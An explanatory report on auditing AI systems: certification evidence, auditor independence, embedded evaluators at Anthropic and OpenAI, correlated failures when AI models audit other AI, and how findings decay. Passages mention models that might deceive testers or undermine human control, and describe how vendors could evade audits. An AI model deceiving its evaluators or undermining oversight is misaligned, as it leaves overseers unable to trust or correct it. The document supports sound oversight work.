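Most audits of AI management have the features that helped PIP. The auditor arrives on an agreed date, works largely from files the company wrote, and reviews the company's tests without testing the product. Software is also easier to swap than silicone. Suppose the CV vendor's file describes a language model that passed every bias test, but in busy weeks the vendor secretly sends some CVs to a cheaper model it never tested. The release records would be perfect, and staff could switch back before the auditor arrived.

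The vendor's invoices might reveal the switch, as PIP's might have done. Model companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. If the tool scored 500,000 CVs in March and each one takes about 2,000 tokens, the vendor should have paid for about a billion tokens. An invoice for 600 million would cover only 300,000 CVs. There could be an innocent explanation, such as unusually short CVs, but the auditor would have reason to ask about the gap and look for a second supplier.

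The auditor could also submit test CVs through the retailer's ordinary account, without telling the vendor, and compare the scores with those in the vendor's file. Because a language model can give slightly different answers to the same input, the auditor should compare a few hundred scores. Cryptographic fingerprints of the software would help too, provided the auditor takes them from the running system and not from a copy the vendor supplies.

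The AI Act gives a notified body the power to do much of this. But Annex VII doesn't require unannounced visits, and a vendor of hiring software normally has no notified body.

The duty to act on evidence may be the most useful part of the Schmitt judgment for AI. The court was interpreting a law on medical devices, so the ruling doesn't automatically apply to the AI Act, but the principle is sensible for any auditor. If several customers complain that the tool's scores changed suddenly in a week when the vendor recorded no release, the auditor shouldn't keep sampling approval forms as planned.

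### Whether certified companies perform better

Few companies deceive their auditors on PIP's scale. For the rest, the dispute is over whether certified management systems reduce harm on average. ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent for long-term studies of certified AI companies, so the best evidence comes from older standards with a similar structure.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business afterwards. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters' better survival doesn't show whether their products were safe.

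In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied legal compliance at 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. By December 2001, 151 of them were certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. The standard doesn't require a company to prove that its compliance has improved, but they estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent breaking clean air rules by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

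Most of this benefit depends on a statistical correction. On average, certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time out of compliance and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. To reach the larger figure, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to seek certification, using its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and other factors. They then compared the facilities' later records, allowing for the possibility that whatever led a facility to certify also affected its compliance. Certification was also associated with better compliance under several other statistical methods. But Potoski and Prakash had no data on other voluntary schemes the facilities had joined, which might explain some of the difference.

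The clean air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting and don't directly limit emissions, so a facility could comply and still pollute heavily. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) therefore compared emissions at more than 3,000 facilities. Those with certificates reduced their emissions more than the others did, again after corrections for past records and the choice to certify.

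A later review gives reasons for caution about the wider literature. In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) searched two decades of research and kept the 94 papers that met their quality standards. Most found benefits, though fewer did so for air and water pollution.

| Outcome | Papers that examined it | Share that found a clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | 14 | 100% |
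| Rigour of environmental practices | 20 | 95% |
| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 92% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

These percentages are shares of papers and don't measure how large the benefits were. In 81% of the 94 papers, researchers measured environmental effects by asking people for their impressions, and only 14% used databases of actual emissions. They usually asked environmental managers, many of whom ran the system they were judging. A comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 would ask the CV vendor's compliance manager whether the certificate had made the tool fairer. Only nine of the papers followed companies over time.

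### Whether better companies choose certification

A company that already takes safety seriously may find it easy to get a certificate. Certified companies would then have better records even if certification changed nothing. Suppose certified companies each had eight serious faults in the year before certification and seven in the year after, while other companies went from ten to nine. The certified companies had fewer faults in both years, but both groups improved by one fault, so there is no sign that the certificate helped. Researchers call this comparison of changes "difference-in-differences".

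Two 2024 studies of OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing safety at work, reached different conclusions. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that obtained certificates with 12,297 that didn't. Two years before certification, the first group's risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower than the second's. Three years after certification, it was 15% lower, which is practically the same. The total number of reportable accidents didn't fall either.

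In the United States, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. But when the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar ones and compared the changes, they estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases serious enough for the employer to transfer someone or restrict their work by 24%.

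Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Companies often spend a long time preparing for certification, and if the Danish workplaces made their improvements early, they would already have been benefiting when the comparison began. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that possibility. The American figures also rely on injuries that employers report, so a change in record-keeping could look like a change in safety. Neither explanation is certain. Based on the two papers, the effect of certification is probably somewhere between nothing and a moderate improvement.

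Potoski and Prakash found that facilities with mixed compliance records were the most likely to certify, and that those with perfect records and those always in violation were the least likely, so the companies that certify are not always the best ones. The estimated benefit of certification was also somewhat smaller for facilities that had always complied.

The importance of self-selection depends on who is using the certificate. The retailer wants to know which vendor is likely to be careful, so a certificate that attracts careful vendors is useful even if it doesn't change their behaviour. A legislator who wants to require certification of every vendor needs evidence that it does change behaviour. Such a law would also make the certificate less useful to the retailer, because careless vendors would have one too.

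Assigning companies at random would largely solve the problem. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections that way. The trade magazine ISHN reports that over the next four years, inspected workplaces in dangerous industries had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower compensation costs than similar workplaces that weren't inspected. These were government inspectors who could impose fines, so the result doesn't apply directly to certification companies. But an AI regulator with too few auditors could choose at random which vendors to audit first, then compare their complaints and impact ratios a year later with those of vendors not yet audited.

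### Audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the Act. The audit covers recommender systems, which are among the most widely used AI systems and choose the posts, videos or products each person sees.

For each obligation, the auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The auditor also gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to set out what it will do, and must justify rejecting any of them. An auditor who can't examine something or form an opinion on it must explain why, so it is worth checking the report for gaps as well as negative findings.

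Some obligations are easy to audit but have little to do with harm. A platform must explain the main factors its recommender system uses and offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. An auditor can check both in a few days, and a platform could meet both while its feed kept showing dieting videos to a teenager with an eating disorder. The Act deals with that danger by requiring platforms to assess serious risks, including risks to mental health, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. An auditor needs evidence about the teenagers to judge whether a measure is effective, and the minutes of a risk committee don't contain it.

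A regulator has since found breaches in areas that these audits cover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for the misleading design of its paid blue tick, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The fine shows that an annual audit didn't replace a regulator with powers to investigate and punish. It doesn't prove that an auditor missed anything. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, before the first yearly audits were complete.

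### Meeting a standard with weak safeguards

A company can also follow its procedures honestly and still have a dangerous system. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, show how this could happen under ISO/IEC 42001. They broke the standard's requirements into 159 audit questions and applied them to Meridian Robotics, an invented company that makes and runs mobile robots. For each question, they recorded whether Meridian met the requirement. They separately scored, from 0 to 4, how well it linked the practice to evidence, carried it out, monitored it, improved it and coordinated it across the parts of the system.

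Meridian met the requirement on 143 of the questions, or 90%. Its average score for monitoring, improvement and coordination reached 2.5 on only 49 of those 143, or 34%. Surve and colleagues chose 2.5 themselves as the threshold for what they call high assurance, but the share stayed between 22% and 46% with four other ways of calculating it.

Meridian's weaknesses were serious. It didn't monitor how well its AI models performed in use, and it hadn't fully checked a supplier's model that recognises the robots' surroundings. It had also left its communication network out of the management system's scope, although the network carries the command to stop. The 90% doesn't reflect these problems, partly because 127 of the 159 questions concern the governance of the company as a whole, and only 32 concern a particular part of the technical system or the people supervising it.

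Surve and colleagues wrote both Meridian's documents and the scoring rules, so the percentages don't show how common the gap is in real companies. Meridian also had seven major nonconformities, any one of which would delay a certificate under a scheme like LRQA's, so it isn't an example of a certified company with a dangerous robot. It still shows why a count of the requirements a company has met is a poor measure of safety.

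Surve and colleagues also applied their questions to a real accident. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. It had lost track of where the pedestrian was, and the remote staff couldn't intervene before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators later criticised how Cruise reported the accident.

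Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of the 159 questions from the public record, and they recorded a nonconformity on 50 of those. Cruise therefore can't be used as an example of a company that met the standard and failed anyway. But the other 108 questions remain open, and a record compiled after an accident mostly describes what went wrong.

The accident helps show what a management audit might miss. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess risks and carry out its plans, but it doesn't specify what a car should do when it loses track of a person. Suppose a taxi company had listed collisions as a risk, tested the pull-over manoeuvre on a hundred simulated crashes and recorded the approval. An auditor might find everything in order, but if none of the simulations placed a person under the car, the software would still contain the dangerous manoeuvre. A vehicle safety engineer might have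 asked for that simulation, but an auditor who knows only management systems probably wouldn't have.

Faults with the same grade can also differ in how much harm fixing them would prevent. Surve and colleagues rated both Cruise's poor disclosure and the taxi's decision to pull over as major nonconformities. Both deserved the grade, but better disclosure could only have helped after the accident, while a rule to stay still might have spared the pedestrian some of the injuries. Surve and colleagues therefore also record where in the system each weakness lies and what action it requires. They don't present their method as a security test, and someone would still have to attack the system to find out whether an outsider could take control of it.

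### What process evidence justifies

An auditor can conclude from records and interviews that a company did what it promised in the cases examined. This evidence also gives some reason to expect that the company will notice and correct future faults, but it doesn't justify concluding that a particular product is safe.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one in five vendors sells a CV tool with a serious bias, and that certification reduces that share by 20%, the reduction Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for workplace injuries. The effect on software could be smaller or larger. A retailer that chooses a certified vendor would still have a 16% chance of buying a biased tool. Now suppose the retailer also tests the tool, using a test that catches nine in ten biased tools and never rejects a good one. If the tool passes, the chance that it is biased falls to 1.9% for a certified vendor and 2.4%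 for an uncertified one.

The certificate adds little on the day of the test. It is more useful a month later, when the vendor releases a version that the retailer hasn't tested. It may also help with faults that the test wasn't designed to find, such as a former engineer's password that still works.

An auditor can often draw a firmer conclusion from bad procedures than from good ones. If the vendor has never tested its tool for bias, its claim that the tool is fair has no basis, even if the claim is true. The auditor can establish this from the files in an afternoon. If the vendor has tested every version, the auditor still has to check whether the tests were good enough and whether the retailer is using the version that passed.

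NTIA recommends that audits at least be able to confirm both a company's claims about its system's performance and limits and how well its internal controls work. For the CV tool, an auditor could check both on a single release by following it through the vendor's approval process and then repeating the bias test on the copy the retailer uses.

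## Whether an auditor paid by the audited company can be independent

Suppose the retailer wants proof that the CV tool is fair, and the vendor hires an audit firm to supply it. The firm repeats the bias test, and the tool fails. The vendor will need another audit next year and can give the work to someone else. The auditors know this when they decide whether to grade the failure major or minor.

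People who distrust audits paid for by the audited company expect many auditors to call the problems they find "minor". Defenders answer that companies have paid for their own financial audits for generations, and that an audit firm depends on its reputation. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, from Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen was one of the best-known firms in the business and approved those accounts anyway, so the fear of losing a reputation doesn't always prevent bad audits.

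### Four ways to influence an audit

A company can influence an audit by choosing and paying the auditor, setting the scope, limiting access and controlling what the auditor publishes.

The fee gets the most attention. Many organisations that assess AI are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can easily come to depend on the companies whose products they evaluate. The company's choice of auditor can also distort the result, even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose the evidence on the CV tool is borderline, and any honest auditor has a 30% chance of passing it. If the vendor sounds out five firms before hiring one, and they judge independently, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one that would pass the tool.

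A vendor that sets an audit's scope can get a favourable report even from a strict auditor. If the vendor asked for a comparison by sex alone, the auditor could truthfully report the CV tool's ratio of 0.83 for women and never see the 0.50 for women in group B.

The vendor might also limit the auditor's access, for example by sharing its test results but not the logs of real applications. It could withhold a bad report, as some employers in New York did after paying for an audit. A company can do either even when the auditor takes no money.

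### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a court order from the 1990s, the factories most likely to pollute had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory picked its own auditor and paid the fee.

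In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe how they and the regulator changed this system for two years. They took 473 factories and placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements
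- technical staff who didn't work for the auditor returned to some of the factories, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones

The other 240 factories kept the old system. The technical staff also took readings at some of these, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

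Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid particles in smoke. Independent readings showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings.

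Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when a central fund paid them and someone might repeat their measurements. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between readings, so this was a modest change for a typical factory. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator could close them.

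The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment without repeated measurements might have done much less, because an auditor with no financial reason to lie can still save time by inventing a reading.

### How far the result applies to AI

A New York bias auditor faces pressures very similar to those on auditors in Gujarat. The employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and the auditor hopes for more work next year. The city could copy the experiment almost exactly by collecting the fees, assigning auditors at random, and having a second firm recalculate some of the ratios from the original records. If the second firm re-checked a randomly chosen fifth of all audits, an auditor who had falsified ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked.

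The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that independent payment and re-checks make audit reports more accurate. It gives much less reason to expect better behaviour where nobody acts on the reports. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding them. New York has no pass mark, so employers there could ignore a more accurate audit.

Audits of frontier developers are harder to re-check than chimney readings. A second crew can repeat a chimney reading within weeks, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a developer's evidence rules out misalignment, as METR and Anthropic did. A re-check could still cover facts, such as whether staff reviewed every alert within a day. Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors, but so few organisations can examine a frontier developer that a random draw might often select the one the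 company would have chosen anyway.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the nearest equivalent for AI. A new federal body would accredit and oversee auditors and assign them to audits, and companies that joined would pay fees into the scheme. Audited companies would no longer choose their auditors, and newer audit firms would have a source of income that didn't depend on pleasing a particular developer.

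The weakness is that companies could choose whether to join, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, whereas a factory in Gujarat had to be audited. The clearinghouse would also be open to political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the work.

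### New rules on auditors' independence

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither requires any company to have an audit.

SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess the safety of AI models and systems. California's Government Operations Agency will direct the scheme, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who proposed the law. The organizations will have to show that they have suitable expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will advise on the safety standards.

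AB 1405 has firmer rules but starts later. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before they offer, sell or carry out an audit covered by the law. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

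A registered auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit. They must also refuse an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these requirements because they already answer to the state's accountancy board.

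Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The official summary of the final law contains neither ban. The general rule on conflicts might still require someone who left the CV vendor in March to refuse an audit of it in April. But an auditor could apparently start discussing a job with the vendor days after finishing the audit, which gives an auditor who hopes to work there a reason to be lenient.

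Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend a law for licensing AI auditors. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

Britain has tried to develop AI auditing as a profession. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 by the UK's technology department, DSIT, identifies problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. The department planned to bring interested organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics for auditors. The government has changed since then, so the plan may change too. A voluntary code would give an honest auditor something to cite when a client asked for a more favourable report, but the client could still hire an auditor who hadn't signed it.

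The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. The AI companies that signed it agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members is meant to oversee the findings. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet its commitment with anything from a year-long investigation to a short review by its own consultants.

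All these measures leave out the main change in the Gujarat experiment, which was to have someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. The Illinois law leaves it out too, letting a frontier developer pick its auditor and pay the fee.

### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI offer

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI announced its own programme in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

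Anthropic's terms are much more generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a report for a Ukrainian news site, describes the terms for METR's six researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the OpenAI agreements in similar detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
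|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A handful of models, selected safety tests, transcripts of earlier tests and training, and safety documents |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, confidential legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
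| Comment on redactions | METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Transluce may say publicly if they significantly affected its conclusions |
| Power to block results | None | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot starting in early December, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still controls much of the assessment. It approves the team's members and decides on their requests for more access. Transluce cautions that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

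The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if it found that the model deceived its testers, it couldn't tell the public. OpenAI's board committee on safety would get the full report, and Transluce can take disputes there. That is a real safeguard, but it relies on people within OpenAI's structure to act on bad news.

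OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosure periods, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use, but a long one could postpone a warning about a model until after it launches.

The companies also differ in how freely assessors can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees the company has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the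 four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of that promise. He notes that OpenAI instead presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, and he finds that claim plausible. The accord is much easier to satisfy than Altman's promise because it doesn't define independence.

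Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, in tests and when OpenAI's own staff use them. A dispute over scope began within weeks. In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

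Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Every evaluator should insist on that right. If Apollo had been forbidden to mention the scope, a report that found no problems would have looked like a finding about OpenAI's models in general.

METR's position at Anthropic also has a weakness, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and the bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed stronger protection through legislation that would require outside evaluation and leave evaluators generally free to publish anything that isn't confidential,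 including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of that bill, quotes the proposal.

### Critics of the audit market

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, sets out eight conditions that outside assessment has to meet to be effective. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says the scope of New York City's hiring law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

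This criticism applies even to honest auditors, whoever pays them. If the vendor showed every customer who asked about discrimination an accurate report that covered only sex, women in group B would be worse off than with no audit, because the retailer would have less reason to look further.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, asks AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who blogs about AI evaluation, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the forum's members share staff, board members and donors with one another and with the AI industry. An evaluator could therefore refuse a developer's money and still depend on people whose wealth comes from AI companies.

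The forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in the standard. One is that its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they did the month before or hope to the month after. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

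In one case Bak-Coleman cites, a person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded that no evaluator was working for Anthropic. California's AB 1405 will forbid a registered auditor from having such discussions, if the work counts as an audit under that law. In another case he cites, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't stop the assessment.

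These examples show that the rules are loose, but not that anyone softened or sharpened a finding. METR's October review was harsh about Anthropic's methods, which is some evidence that METR can criticise a company it works closely with. But readers have no second assessment to compare the review with. In Gujarat, nobody knew how many reports were false until someone else repeated the measurements.

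### Accreditation and quality review

The assurance industry replies that other professions have dealt with the same problem. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start, use stated criteria, explain their methods and have their work independently reviewed. Accreditation would give customers another reason to trust auditors' competence and impartiality. Desai also warns against hiring a firm to judge controls that it helped to design. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if customers and regulators insisted on accreditation.

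EY's *AI assessments* (2025) makes a related argument, that professional accountants already have the right training and ethical foundation. EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms, also sells assurance. The European think tank interface, which does not sell assurance, also favours accreditation. It wants the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators of general-purpose models, partly to ensure that they are independent.

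The case for some kind of professional control is strong. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. In such a market, the retailer cannot easily tell a competent auditor from a consultant who just fills in a template. Accreditation would help, and certification companies that follow ISO/IEC 42006 already have to show that they are impartial.

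It works less well against an auditor who wants to please a client. TÜV Rheinland was an approved notified body and still missed PIP's industrial silicone. A quality reviewer normally reads an auditor's files, and the false reports in Gujarat would have looked normal there. A reviewer might have noticed how many readings fell just below the limit, but only a new measurement could prove a particular reading false. Desai's reviews would be more convincing if the reviewer repeated some of the auditor's tests.

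An auditor paid by the company can still report honestly, and many probably do. But a company that chooses the auditor, sets the scope and decides whether to publish can get a favourable report even from an honest auditor. The retailer should therefore ask the vendor who set the scope of the audit, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, and whether the vendor has commissioned any other audits. For simple factual findings, such as an impact ratio, the best remedy anyone has tested is to assign auditors centrally and re-check their work at random. For judgements about a frontier developer, the most practical protection at present is the evaluator's right to publish, including the right to describe what the company refused to show.

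### When AI models do some of the auditing

Auditors increasingly use AI models to read logs and test controls, which creates a non-financial conflict of interest. For example, an audit firm might use a language model to check 40,000 of the CV tool's short explanations for unfairness. If the same model wrote those explanations, it may miss flaws in the reasoning because it is prone to the same errors.

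*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes grading such an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions. The paper uses "substrate" to mean the technical parts a system depends on, such as its model, its safety filters and the computers that run it.

| Question | Lowest grade (0) | Highest grade (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The company reviews itself | Someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access |
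| Do the auditor's AI and the audited AI share parts that could fail together? | They run on the same model | A person or a conventional program carries out the check |
| Who could have falsified the evidence? | Anyone, because it is the AI agent's own account of what it did | Nobody without detection, because secure hardware creates the records |

An outside firm that the company pays gets a 2 on the first question. Logs that the provider controls get a 1 on the third, since the provider can alter them but the agent can't. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the CV vendor pays an outside firm that uses the tool's own model to read the vendor's logs, the grades are 2, 0 and 1, so the audit gets a 0. Switching to an unrelated model would raise the overall grade only to 1, because the vendor could still have changed the logs.

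The mathematics behind the second question is straightforward. Let *p* be the chance that either AI misses a given fault, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then:

- chance that both miss the fault = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two AIs each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults escape both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% escape both. With a correlation of 1, 20% escape both, because the second AI catches no faults that the first missed.

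Adding more copies of the auditing model doesn't solve this. A group of *n* auditors with correlation *ρ* is equivalent to only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. Choosing models from different companies may not be enough either. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes.

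In one calculation, an internal team that used a second agent and the provider's logs would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. This figure doesn't measure real audits. It depends on the assumptions that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, and that the internal team reports a fault 60% of the time.

The lowest-grade rule makes sense when the auditor's conclusion depends on all three parts, even though one weak part cancels the benefit of two good ones. An independent, well-paid auditor who reads falsified logs will reach the wrong conclusion in good faith. A firm can raise a low grade cheaply by having a person repeat the most important checks. For the CV tool, a recruiter could read a few hundred of the explanations the model approved.

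An audit can earn a high grade even if the auditor looked at the wrong things. Records can be genuine and still cover only part of what happened, so the proposal also requires each important record to include a statement of whether it is complete, which cases it was drawn from and what it leaves out. If the vendor's secure logs covered only the CVs sent to its main model, they would be accurate, but the auditor couldn't use them to check the CVs sent to a cheaper model.

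## How long an audit's findings hold after the system changes

An auditor can examine the CV-screening tool thoroughly and report on it accurately in March, but by June the retailer may be using a tool that behaves differently. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Some people therefore prefer continuous monitoring, in which software measures a system's behaviour and raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside set limits. Defenders of periodic audits reply that an alarm covers only what someone chose to measure. An auditor who spends weeks at the vendor can ask why a manager approved a release, and may find a problem that nobody thought to monitor.

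Monitoring can also be slow to detect harm to a small group. The retailer gets about 200 applications a year from women in group B, or about 17 a month. Suppose these women used to advance at the same 32% rate as the men in B, and a new version of the tool halves their rate. An alarm that goes off when two or fewer of the 17 advance would have a 53% chance of missing the change in the first month. It would also go off in about 6% of months even though their rate had not dropped.

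### What can change

The vendor can change the tool without touching the language model, for example by rewording the model's instructions, loosening a filter or connecting the tool to another database. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, also counts changes in who is responsible for monitoring or human oversight.

The retailer can change the tool too. In one of Schnurr's examples, an HR department uses settings the vendor provides to adjust the weights for ranking candidates and lower the cut-off. Different people will then get interviews, even though nobody has altered the code or the training data.

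A finding can also go out of date even when neither company changes anything. Applicants may start sending photographs of printed CVs, which the model reads less accurately. Recruiters who questioned the scores in their first month may have stopped by their twelfth.

Sometimes the change happens in another AI system that the audited one relies on. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first program's supplier recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program may then get worse, because its developers tested it with the old estimates. An auditor who looked only for changes to the alarm program would find none.

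### What an auditor checks after release

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 requires a provider to be able to identify every version of its system, link each one to the right documents and trace which companies received it. It also recommends linking each version to the AI model inside it. An auditor could pick a date and ask the vendor which model scored the retailer's CVs that day. If the vendor can't answer, it will be hard to tell which findings apply to which decisions.

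The provider must also control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. The auditor would ask for the review of a recent change and check whether it covered new risks, gaps in monitoring and updates to the technical documentation. A supplier might replace a model without warning, so the vendor needs a way to notice, such as scoring the same hundred CVs every morning and investigating if the results shift.

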